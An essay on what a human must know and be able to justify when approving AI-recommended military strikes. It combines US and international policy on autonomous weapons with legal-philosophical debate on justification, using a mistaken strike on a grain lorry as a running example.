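# Justifying human approval of lethal and strategic military decisions made with AI

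## What does a human do when authorising an attack planned with AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, pick out possible targets, rank them and suggest how to attack them. They usually add that a human makes the final decision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US defence official described it as established policy that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not settle what the person must know before approving an attack that may kill people, what anyone must be able to show afterwards, or why the reasons should be a human's at all. The same questions apply to strategic decisions, which affect the whole conflict or the state, such as going to war or using nuclear weapons.

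Militaries already use AI widely to plan attacks. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Human pilots still steer most of them over a live link, but a program called Delta gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield and of whose drone is where. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme.

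### One target from detection to assessment

Suppose an army is hunting a rocket-firing truck parked under trees beside a farm. Armies divide the work of striking it in different ways, and the work can take minutes or weeks, but most of it falls into seven stages.

The first is detection. A drone's camera records a warm shape. On a busy front nobody has time to watch every feed, so software scans the feeds and flags what might matter. An analyst may never look at a recording the software doesn't flag. Delta takes in video from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare data and reports that civilians send through chatbots.

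The next step is to identify the shape, which could be a launcher, a grain lorry or a decoy. CSIS reports that software for recognising types of target is routine in Ukraine. American planners also want AI to check whether data from several sensors agree, according to a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV, on the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026.

Intelligence staff then nominate the truck as a target. Missiles and aircraft are limited, so somebody has to rank it against other targets. Maven does some of this work for US forces. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Maven as a tool for analysing intelligence and evaluating what to strike.

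Lawyers and damage analysts review the nomination. They ask whether the law of armed conflict permits the attack and how many civilians it would probably harm, and they may change the weapon or the time of the attack. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public maps, which might flag a "barracks" for human review if the map shows a clinic there.

The commander says yes, no or not yet, probably without ever having seen the truck. The file holds an image, a label, a position, a damage estimate and a proposed weapon, all produced at earlier stages. The commander therefore approves an attack on whatever the file describes. If a grain lorry has been mislabelled as a rocket launcher, the commander approves the destruction of a rocket launcher, but the missile destroys the lorry.

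Releasing the weapon is a separate act from authorising the attack, and other people often do it. According to CSIS, a strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. AI helps with navigation and with recognising the target on approach. Between approval and impact, a targeted truck may drive off or a family may walk into the yard. The value of the earlier approval then depends on whether someone can notice the change and stop the attack.

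The last step is assessment, in which analysts study images of the site to judge what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. If nobody catches a mistake at this stage, it is recorded as a success.

DiNapoli (2026), an American army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop using "human in the loop" as a test. He objects that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only "on" the loop, as a supervisor, if it covers just speed and distance. His more damaging objection is that the phrase sets no minimum standard for the human's review. An army could truthfully report a human in the loop whether the commander spent an hour on the truck's file or three seconds. The phrase also draws attention away from people earlier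 in the process, such as the analyst who accepted the label, whose error even a careful commander may be unable to catch.

### What exactly the commander approves

Up to the moment of approval, the software in the truck's story is a decision-support system, which gathers or ranks information, or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. By contrast, Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view and report that the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states share it.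 The definition is broad enough to include missiles that home in on radar signals and automatic interceptors that have existed for decades, and a weapon needs no AI to meet it.

If the commander approves a strike on the truck by the farm, and the missile steers itself to that truck, the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous, because an operator chose the target. If the commander instead sends a drone to search the valley for six hours and attack any launcher of that model, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The commander has not chosen the truck by the farm and may not know it exists.

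Authorisation can mean permitting one specific attack, or permitting a class of attacks within stated limits. The directive distinguishes a "specific target group", which is a discrete set such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, from a type of target, such as a model of tank. A weapon that searches for a type of target is selecting targets itself.

The two kinds of approval rest on different evidence. Before approving one strike, a commander can weigh what the sensors show about a particular truck. Before approving a class of strikes, the commander can only weigh how often the drone mistakes lorries for launchers, who else drives through the valley, and how long the situation there will hold. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, foresaw AI determining targets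 and told a conference that humans would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. Such confidence is a reason of the second kind, a belief about the machine's general performance, and it may be well founded without providing any information about a particular target.

Some class approvals are fairly easy to defend. The directive exempts certain weapons from its most senior review if an operator supervises them, they protect a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, and they target objects rather than people. An object flying at a warship at high speed is seldom civilian. Specialists disagree about other cases. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly beside a piloted jet while the pilot, in the words of a former Air Force secretary, is "calling plays". A pilot who calls the play has plainly authorised something, but DiNapoli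 cites a former NATO secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

The line between advisory software and weapons is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which in practice leaves out most targeting software. CSIS objects that the definition depends on what a system does, and that software which picks a target and assigns a drone to it will soon be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. It proposes counting any such software as an autonomous weapon, whether or not it is inside a munition. This is persuasive for software that sends the drone by itself, but it does not cover the more common case, in which software labels and ranks targets and a person approves them, but the approval adds little. DiNapoli identifies a regulatory gap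 at that point, in the development of targets.

The gap helps to explain an odd feature of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. But such a bar would not affect the kind of use the Pentagon described in operations against Iran, where the military was already using the company's tools and, by the Pentagon's account, commanders remained in charge of every decision.

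### Authorising, justifying, explaining and answering for an attack

Suppose the truck did turn out to be a grain lorry, and the strike killed the farmer. People might then make four different requests, and officials often respond to one by answering another.

A log entry with a name and a time establishes who authorised the attack, and would do so even if the commander had approved the strike without opening the file.

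Someone may ask for an explanation of why something happened. Perhaps the lorry's frame resembled launch rails from above, and the software had learned from few pictures of farm vehicles. Even a complete explanation may not justify what happened. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the technology scholar Kevin Baker wrote that people had failed to update a database, and that others had built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. If he is right, his account explains the strike but gives us no reason to think it was permissible.

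A justification shows that the attack was permissible for adequate reasons. For the lorry, it would have to set out what information the commander had and why that was enough. An excuse instead concedes that the act was wrong but denies that the person deserves blame, for instance because a subordinate had falsified the file.

Accountability, finally, means that the commander must answer to someone for the attack and bear the consequences. An officer may have to answer for a justified strike and be cleared, but someone who had no reasons for approving a strike can also be held accountable. The defence official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. That statement identifies whom the public should question. The prospect of blame gives the operator a reason to be careful, but it does not establish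 how careful he must be or what he should find out before approving an attack.

### What current rules demand of the approver

US policy does not require a human to approve every engagement, although many people, including some in the military, believe it does. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against drones told reporters that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong" about the directive, then in its 2012 version. The 2023 version does not require this either. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. For a weapon that hunts launchers for six hours, the appropriate level might be one decision at the start and none afterwards.

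Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) listed the phrase among the ambiguities that the revision had missed a chance to clear up. A flexible word has some merit, because one directive has to cover both ship defences and roaming drones, but it also makes it hard to show that a given approver exercised too little judgment.

One clause of the directive requires people who authorise the use of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. This comes close to a duty to have reasons, because a commander cannot take care, or apply the law, without considering the facts of the attack. The directive does not require the commander to write down those reasons or anything else, though the unit may require it in its own orders or logs. The directive does require a good deal of documentation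 about the weapon itself. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding (the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need), lawyers must review them, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology. Officials must document even a finding that a weapon needs no senior approval.

The Pentagon does require written reasons for some other decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 to speed up the supply of counter-drone equipment. Officials who reject a request under it must give a signed explanation. The memorandum does not change the rules on using the equipment, but it makes it hard to argue that busy staff cannot provide written reasons.

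The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 points towards less human approval. The Pentagon has not published it, and what the public knows comes from Bloomberg's reading. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. This would change what happens when the human does nothing. When a human initiates attacks, a commander who is distracted or unsure does not act, and there is no strike. When AI initiates them and a human monitors, the same inaction lets the strike go ahead, so the human needs a reason to stop an attack instead of a reason to launch one.

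The drafters warned against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They called for unambiguous ethical guidelines but did not supply any, and they kept commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations and for obeying the law of war. Bloomberg does not report any requirement that a commander, or a monitor who lets an attack proceed, give reasons for the decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is about current practice, so it can be true even if the doctrine prepares for a different one.

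An update to Directive 3000.09 might have included ethical guidance. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but there was no public sign of the new text as of early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

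The memorandum requires little of an approver. It keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", which CSIS reads as placing accountability at every level of command. But that sentence ends a paragraph on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and it refers to obligations in those areas. The memorandum calls for weapons AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition even if nobody had approved an attack beforehand.

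Congress has come closer to requiring a record. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send the full Senate a draft of the annual defence bill that includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep "records of target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from any part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the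 technology. Much of the checking would fall to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

In the case of the grain lorry, the required records would help explain the targeting by showing which images produced the label and how the software came to rank the target. They would not show whether the commander looked at the label or why the commander thought it good enough, and the draft as described does not require the commander's own reasons. An inquiry would still be much better off with such a log, because it could at least compare the commander's later story with what was on the screen.

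It is not law either. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and that spending and Iran were the main obstacles. In early December the Pentagon was still preparing proposals for a new autonomous warfare command to put to Congress that month, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the provisions fail, they may well return, because Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text.

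International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, campaigners blame the weaker wording chiefly on Russia, and also on the United States.

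The decision does not yet place any duty on people who approve attacks, and the text the experts draft may not apply to most of them either. The definition the expert group agreed on in 2026, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This seems to exclude software that finds a truck, labels it, ranks it and waits for a commander to approve the attack, however little the commander does before approving it.

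## Can facts learned afterwards justify a decision?

Imagine that an officer approves the strike on the truck by the farm without opening the file. The software has labelled the truck a rocket launcher, and forty more recommendations are waiting. The missile hits, and a drone later films launch rails and burnt rockets in the wreck. If anyone asks why the strike was permissible, the army can truthfully answer that the truck was a launcher. This is a retrospective reason, meaning one offered after the act, whether or not the officer knew it at the time. A prospective reason is a consideration available to him beforehand, and he had not looked at any.

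Philosophers of criminal law have argued for about half a century over whether a fact can justify an act if the person acting did not know about it. Westen (2018) doubts in *Unwitting Justification* that his colleagues could document any real case except an English one from 1850. Software that recommends targets faster than anyone can study them could produce such cases every day.

### A constable who did not know he was right

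*Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (Smith, 1989) describes the case of *R v Dadson*. Dadson was a constable guarding a copse with a loaded gun because people had been stealing wood from it. A man came out with stolen wood, ignored Dadson's shouts and ran. Dadson had no other way to stop him and shot him in the leg. The court assumed that the law then allowed a person to wound an escaping felon to arrest him. Stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief had two earlier convictions for it. This thief had them, but Dadson did not know that. The judge told the jury that a felony unknown to Dadson did not justify the shooting. The jury convicted him of shooting with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, and the judges who reviewed the case thought the conviction right.

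The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams thought the decision in Dadson was wrong. He argued that the same principle would lead to an absurd result: a British soldier who killed an enemy in battle, believing he was killing his own drill sergeant, would be a murderer. Smith agreed with Williams about the soldier but not about Dadson. English law defined murder as killing someone "under the Queen's peace", which excludes an enemy making war on the Queen. The soldier therefore needs no defence, because he has not done what the law of murder forbids. Dadson needed one because he had wounded a man on purpose, which is against the law.

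This distinction applies to the officer too. If the launcher had an enemy crew, then by Smith's reasoning the officer would not be guilty of murdering them, however little he had read. That would not show that he had adequate reasons for killing them, or rule out that he had neglected his duty.

Smith defended the result in *Dadson*, arguing that someone who shoots without knowing of any justification behaves no better if one happens to exist. But he thought the choice of rule was a matter of policy that logic could not settle, and Parliament later chose a different rule for arrests. A 1984 statute let anyone arrest a person who was in fact guilty of a serious enough offence, even without grounds for suspicion. Anyone who used force still had to show that they meant to make an arrest.

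### The deed and the reason for it

The dispute depends on a distinction that the legal philosopher John Gardner drew in *Justifications and Reasons* (1996). A guiding reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not the agent knows of it. An explanatory reason is one for which the agent acts. The thief's record was, at least in law, a guiding reason for Dadson to shoot, but it could not have been his explanatory reason because he did not know about it.

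Robinson (1975), in *A Theory of Justification*, argued that the criminal law exists to prevent harm and should not cover acts that turn out to cause no net harm. Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, defended this as the "deeds" theory, against a "reasons" theory in which justification depends on the agent's reasons for acting. Part of his case concerns how the law guides the public. According to Ferzan, in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?* (2012), Robinson separates the rules for how citizens should behave from the principles courts use to decide whom to blame. "You may hit someone who is attacking you" is a rule for citizens, and it depends on whether there is an attack. A court may excuse someone who hits another person because he reasonably but wrongly thinks he is being attacked, but he has still done something that people should not do.

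The deeds theory also gives a sensible answer about third parties. Suppose that Betty reasonably but mistakenly believes Carla is attacking her, and that Donald can see there is no attack. On Robinson's view, as Ferzan explains it, Donald should not throw Betty a weapon, however reasonable her mistake. In the same way, an analyst who can see grain sacks on another camera should not help strike the truck just because the commander's file looks convincing. The chapter *Testing Competing Theories* also reports a study in which the public's views of disputed cases fitted the deeds theory better than the reasons theory. This is good evidence about which criminal verdicts people would accept, but weaker evidence about what an officer owes to the people he may kill.

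George Fletcher replied to Robinson in a 1975 article, *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*. Fletcher thought justification required both the right deed and the right reason, and so did Gardner. For Gardner, an act was justified only if an undefeated guiding reason in its favour was also the agent's own reason for acting. A reason is undefeated, roughly, if the case for the act is at least as strong as the case against it. A brief restatement of *Justifications and Reasons* gives the example of a man who mows the lawn at daybreak only to annoy neighbours who don't deserve it. There may be excellent reasons to mow the lawn then, but he has not acted on any of them, so he is not justified.

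Gardner argues that motives matter even when the outcome is the same, because guiding reasons can influence conduct only through people who act on them. Someone who looks for a good reason before acting will do the right thing more often than someone who acts from spite, so even a legal system meant only to prevent harm should encourage people to act on the right reasons. It follows that harms and benefits count differently. A farmer's death counts against the strike even if the officer didn't know he was there, but a benefit the officer didn't know about does not help justify his decision.

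Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, finds a gap in this account. A surgeon operates to prolong her patient's life. She thinks the patient's consent is irrelevant and does not ask about it, but the patient has in fact consented and the operation works. Prolonging life is a good reason to operate, the consent removes the objection to acting on that reason, and the surgeon does act on it. She therefore passes Gardner's test, although she has treated the patient with contempt. Edwards would also require the agent to have reasonable grounds for regarding the reason as good enough. He compares the case to a basketball player who scores only because a gust of wind carries her shot into the hoop, not because of her skill.

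Gardner later adopted a similar condition, which Edwards (2025) explains in *Justification as Excuse Plus*. Under this condition, an act is justified only if the agent would have had an excuse if the reason for it had failed. Edwards tests this on an English case in which the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins and save one, Jodie, although the other, Mary, would die within minutes. If Jodie had also died, because of an undetectable allergy to a drug used in the operation, the surgeons would have killed both children. They would still have had an excuse, because nobody could have expected them to know about the allergy. Their decision therefore meets the condition, but that of the surgeon who ignored consent does not, since she would have had no excuse if the patient had refused.

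### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

Derek Parfit's distinction between several senses of "permissible" resolves some of this disagreement. Edwards defines them as follows. An act is impermissible in the fact-relative sense if the facts, known or unknown, give the agent decisive reason not to do it. It is impermissible in the evidence-relative sense if the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe that such a reason exists. An act is permissible in the belief-relative sense if it would be permissible were the agent's beliefs true, however silly they are. If a commander has strong evidence that a grain lorry is a launcher, attacking it is permissible relative to the evidence but impermissible relative to the facts.

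The best-known argument for judging by the evidence comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who published it in 1991. In his example, a doctor has a patient with a skin complaint that is unpleasant but not dangerous. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

The argument does not depend on particular numbers, but they make it easier to see. Let a complete cure be worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −1,000, with an even chance that B is the cure. The expected value of each drug is then:

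- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −450
- Drug C: the same, −450

The doctor should obviously prescribe A, although she knows that it is not the best drug for the patient. One of the other two drugs, B or C, would be better by 10 points, but she would have to guess which, and guessing would kill half her patients. With these values, she would have to be more than 99 percent sure that B was the cure before choosing it over A. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman concludes from cases like this that moral obligation depends on the available evidence, because a conscientious person would choose A while knowing that it was not the best.

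A targeting decision can have the same structure. Suppose an officer sees two trucks on a road and knows that one is a launcher and the other is a farmer's lorry, but cannot tell which is which. He can strike either truck or wait for the drone to pass again, at a small risk that the launcher will get away. Waiting is the right choice on any values that make killing the farmer much worse than a short delay, even if nobody can say exactly how much worse. If the officer guesses and hits the launcher, he has done what was best given all the facts, but he was still reckless because he did not know which truck he was striking.

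Even people who say that the facts decide find it hard to avoid judging by the evidence. Ferzan argues that Robinson himself judges by the evidence in some cases. His formula for forbidden risks permits a driver to run a red light for a passenger who seems to be dying but is only hungover. His account of self-defence permits a man to shoot an attacker who is raising a knife, even if the attacker would have changed his mind. But if a jogger stabs a stranger who grabs her arm from behind, and the stranger only wanted to return her keys, Robinson says she is excused but not justified. Ferzan objects that all three people made reasonable mistakes, so the cases should be treated alike. She also points out that risk exists only for people who do not know everything. An omniscient observer would know whether the truck is a launcher or a lorry, and would not assign a 20 percent chance to killing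 a farmer.

Westen discusses a related objection from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. If a man asks whether he may fire at random into a full theatre, someone who judges only by the facts seems bound to answer that it depends on whom he hits. Westen, who takes Robinson's side, replies that he would tell the man not to try to kill people whom he believes, or ought to know, he has no justification for killing. This is good advice, but what the man ought to know depends on the evidence he has. The deeds theory is then only a way to classify the act once it is over, and an officer reading a file must still decide by the evidence.

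### Can success justify a gamble?

Bernard Williams gave outcomes a larger role. In *Moral Luck* (1976) he imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who deserts his family to try to become a great artist without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams held that only success could justify the choice, so the painter cannot justify it when he leaves but may be able to years later. If an injury on the voyage stopped him from ever painting, nobody would learn whether he had been right to go. The choice would turn out to be unjustified only if he painted and the pictures were bad.

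Thomas Nagel objected that success might determine how the painter felt about his life without justifying him morally. Williams had allowed that the deserted family could still have a fair complaint against the painter. Other critics treat good paintings as evidence that the painter already had talent when he left. If anything justified him, they argue, it was that talent or his grounds for believing in it. A defender of Williams can answer that until the paintings exist, there is no settled fact for them to reveal. This is fairly plausible for art but not for the officer's decision, because the truck by the farm was already either a launcher or a lorry when the officer clicked.

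One can also object that winning does not make a bet wise. A man who stakes his family's savings on a single number at roulette acts foolishly even if the number comes up.

Even if Williams is right about the painter, his argument does little to justify the decision of an officer who has not read the file. The painter could find out whether he had the gift only by going, whereas the officer could have learned a good deal by reading for a minute. Leaders who take a country to war and expect later events to justify it are more like the painter, although the people who suffer when they fail are seldom the ones who chose to take the risk.

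### Four approvals of the same strike

The case of the truck by the farm can vary in two ways. The truck is either an enemy launcher, and so a lawful target, or a grain lorry, and the officer's reasons are either adequate or inadequate. His reasons are adequate if the file contains clear images from two sensors and he has studied them and found nothing against the strike. They are inadequate if the file contains one blurred image and a note of conflicting data from the second sensor, and he has not opened the file. In all these cases, he knows nothing about how often the software is right.

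| Approval | Deeds theory (Robinson) | Right deed for the right reason (Gardner in 1996) | Reasonable grounds required too (Edwards) | Relative to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, adequate reasons | Justified | Justified | Justified | Permissible |
| Grain lorry, adequate reasons | Unjustified but excused | Unjustified but excused | Unjustified but excused | Permissible |
| Launcher, inadequate reasons | Justified | Depends on why he approved | Unjustified | Impermissible |
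| Grain lorry, inadequate reasons | Unjustified, no excuse | Unjustified, no excuse | Unjustified, no excuse | Impermissible |

When a careful officer destroys the grain lorry, the accounts differ mostly about whether to call the strike justified or excused. He is not to blame under any of them, and commanders are also judged under the law of armed conflict on the information available at the time. But the word may matter to the farmer's family. Calling the strike justified suggests that it was right to kill the farmer, while calling it excused concedes that he should not have died. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels. The officer is in the same position, and he can owe the family an acknowledgement, perhaps more, even though he was not careless.

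The table leaves out cases where a strike is lawful for a reason the officer didn't know. Suppose the careful officer mistakes a grain truck for a launcher, and the truck turns out to have artillery shells hidden under the grain, which make it a lawful target. On the deeds theory, the shells justify him. Edwards disagrees, because the officer's good judgment and his good result are unconnected. The officer is blameless, but he has to defend himself with what he believed about launchers, not with the shells. This seems right, because if any lawful reason discovered later could justify a strike, an army could search the wreckage until it found one.

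### When an unread recommendation proves correct

The hardest of the four cases is the officer who approves a strike without reading the recommendation and destroys a real launcher. He is justified under the deeds theory, but its defenders can still support punishing him. Westen discusses Jill, who shoots Earl in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose, unaware that Earl is about to murder someone and that only her bullet can stop him. Westen would convict her of attempted murder. He thinks she deserves as much punishment as any murderer, but that people are relieved at how things turned out and may fairly punish her less. He takes the idea from Plato, who wanted a lighter penalty for someone who tries to kill and fails.

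The officer differs from Jill because she believed that she was killing a man without justification, while he did not bother to find out whether the strike was justified. According to Westen, most American jurisdictions punish attempts only when the person acted with purpose or knowledge, although many can punish reckless conduct as endangerment. A defender of the deeds theory could therefore call the strike justified and the officer reckless. That position is consistent, and it explains why nobody would regret the launcher's destruction. But relief at the result is no reason to approve the next recommendation without checking.

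On Gardner's 1996 account, whether the officer was justified depends on why he clicked. When a rule forbids an act except for certain reasons, as rules on killing do, only those reasons can justify it. If he approved to clear the queue before his shift ended, he had no such reason and was not justified. If he assumed that the software had found a launcher, his reason was that the truck was an enemy launcher, which was both true and a permitted reason for attacking it. Gardner says that a person who acts on a hunch is moved by its content and is justified if it proves correct. By that standard, the officer who trusted the software is justified even though, like the one clearing his queue, he clicked without reading. His case is also stronger than that of Dadson, who did not even suspect that the thief was a felon.

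This is too generous to the trusting officer, and the test that Gardner later adopted corrects it. Suppose the truck had been the grain lorry. The officer could not have said that the evidence misled him, because he had not looked at it, and the file he ignored contained a warning. He would have had no excuse for killing the farmer, so under the test he has no justification for destroying the launcher. Edwards argues for this on the ground that luck cannot decide whether a person is at fault. He accepts that a careful officer can lose his justification because the truck turns out to be a lorry, but denies that a careless officer can gain one because it turns out to be a launcher.

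Suppose instead that the unread file had contained two clear images of a launcher. The strike would then have been permissible relative to the evidence, because the available evidence was strong. But the officer would have been lucky both that the truck was a launcher and that the file supported the strike. An inquiry that found strong evidence in the file and a destroyed launcher would still have to ask what the officer relied on before it could know whether anyone had made a judgment.

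Edwards denies that calling the destruction of a real launcher unjustified implies that somebody should have stopped it. The strike can be worth carrying out even though the officer is not yet justified in approving it. A bystander who knows all the facts knows that the reasons for the act outweigh the reasons against it, so she has no justification for preventing it by force. For example, an analyst who knows that the truck is a launcher should not sabotage the strike because the officer is lazy. She should tell him what she knows, which would give him the reason he lacks.

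The strongest practical argument against judging approvals by their results is that doing so can count careless approvals as sound. Suppose the software is right nine times in ten and the officer, who does not know this, accepts a hundred recommendations unread. On average he will destroy ninety real launchers and ten lorries. If his superiors look only at what the missiles hit, they will find ninety good decisions and ten bad ones, although he did the same thing every time. Whether they discipline him for the ten or blame the software, they will have accepted the other ninety approvals even though he never checked whether he was about to kill a farmer.

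## Why should the reasons be a human's, and to whom are they owed?

An army could remove the officer who approves everything without reading it. The software would still be right nine times in ten, the missiles would launch sooner, and nobody would have to pretend that the officer had made a judgment. Anyone who wants a person in that role therefore has to explain what purpose the person serves.

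The usual reason for requiring human approval is that people catch mistakes, but this reason holds only while people catch more mistakes than they make. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that most objections to autonomous weapons had this weakness. They called such objections contingent because better technology could remove them, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains. Several philosophers and lawyers have looked for a reason to keep the human that would hold even if the software outperformed every officer.

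### What an attacker could say to the victim

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, was writing about Vietnam and Hiroshima, not about machines. He held that people who fight each other are still dealing with each other as persons, and that this limits what they may do. A gunner may shoot a man who is throwing grenades at him. He may not shoot the man's wife and children to distract him, even if that would work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

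1. Attacking someone puts the attacker in a special relation to that person.
2. The attacker therefore needs a justification that he could offer to the victim, and not only to the world at large.
3. Only something about the victim, such as the threat he poses, can supply that justification.
4. So an attack based on nothing about its victim is unjustified, however much good it does.

Nagel argued that a soldier with a bayonet could say to his enemy, "It's either you or me," but that nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. A utilitarian might reply that he would say exactly that if enough lives depended on it, and would expect a reasonable victim to agree. Nagel thought this reply ignored the relation between attacker and victim, but he called his own account tentative. He also accepted that in extreme circumstances someone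 might have no choice but to do a terrible thing, though doing it would still not be justified.

The careful officer who destroyed the grain lorry could tell the farmer's family that clear images from two sensors had shown what looked like launch rails. The officer who never opened the file could say only that the software had picked the lorry and that he had forty more recommendations to get through. Nagel's principle also rules out justifying the strike on the grounds that the grain was on its way to enemy troops. He thought that people who supply an army's weapons contribute to the threat, but that farmers and food suppliers serve soldiers' needs as human beings and are not legitimate targets.

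This bears more on which reasons can justify an attack than on who must have them. A drone that attacks launchers because they are launchers selects targets by a feature Nagel would accept. A requirement for human approval follows only if we add his further claim that a hostile act should express an attitude towards the person attacked. On the usual view, software has no such attitude, and Nagel thought an attack without one became "a purely bureaucratic operation". Human Rights Watch similarly objects, on grounds of human dignity, that autonomous weapons would reduce people to data points.

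The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus doubts that ordinary warfare meets this standard. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) gives the example of an artillery operator who fires a shell towards enemy positions and kills whoever happens to be there. Nobody will know why one soldier died and the next did not. If that does not violate the dead soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why a drone would violate a soldier's dignity by attacking one of three. This is a strong reply to the claim about dignity, but it does not defeat Nagel's test, because the operator could still tell the soldier that he was part of a force attacking the operator's side. A commander who sent a drone to hunt launchers could say something similar, if the commander had decided what it would attack and why. Nagel's argument therefore supports having a person with reasons for the attack, but that person need not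 have considered each target.

### A considered decision every time

The philosopher Peter Asaro wants a human decision about each attack. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) starts from the premise that the law of armed conflict requires interpretation and cannot be applied mechanically. For example, civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. Suppose a farmer lets a launcher crew park under his trees. Someone has to judge whether he is helping the crew or is afraid of them, and whether the help is direct enough to count.

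Asaro's other premise is that a commander can pass the power to kill down the chain of command only to someone who can bear responsibility for using it, and must then supervise that person. Software cannot bear responsibility, so he concludes that a commander may not delegate the decision to it, however well it performs.

Language models now argue either side of a legal question on request, which weakens the premise about interpretation. Asaro wrote that no known program could draw on incompatible readings of a law, and that perhaps none ever would. The premise about authority is stronger because it does not depend on what software can do. Asaro supports it by comparing targeting with a trial, where people have a right to question how a rule applies to them and to appeal to human understanding. But the driver of the truck, unlike a defendant, gets no hearing, whether a person or a program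 decides to attack him.

Asaro also sets out what a legitimate decision requires, and this part of his argument applies directly to advisory software. He says that having a human in the process is necessary but not enough. The person needs:

- time to deliberate
- suitable training
- enough information for a meaningful decision
- responsibility for the decision, and someone to answer to for it

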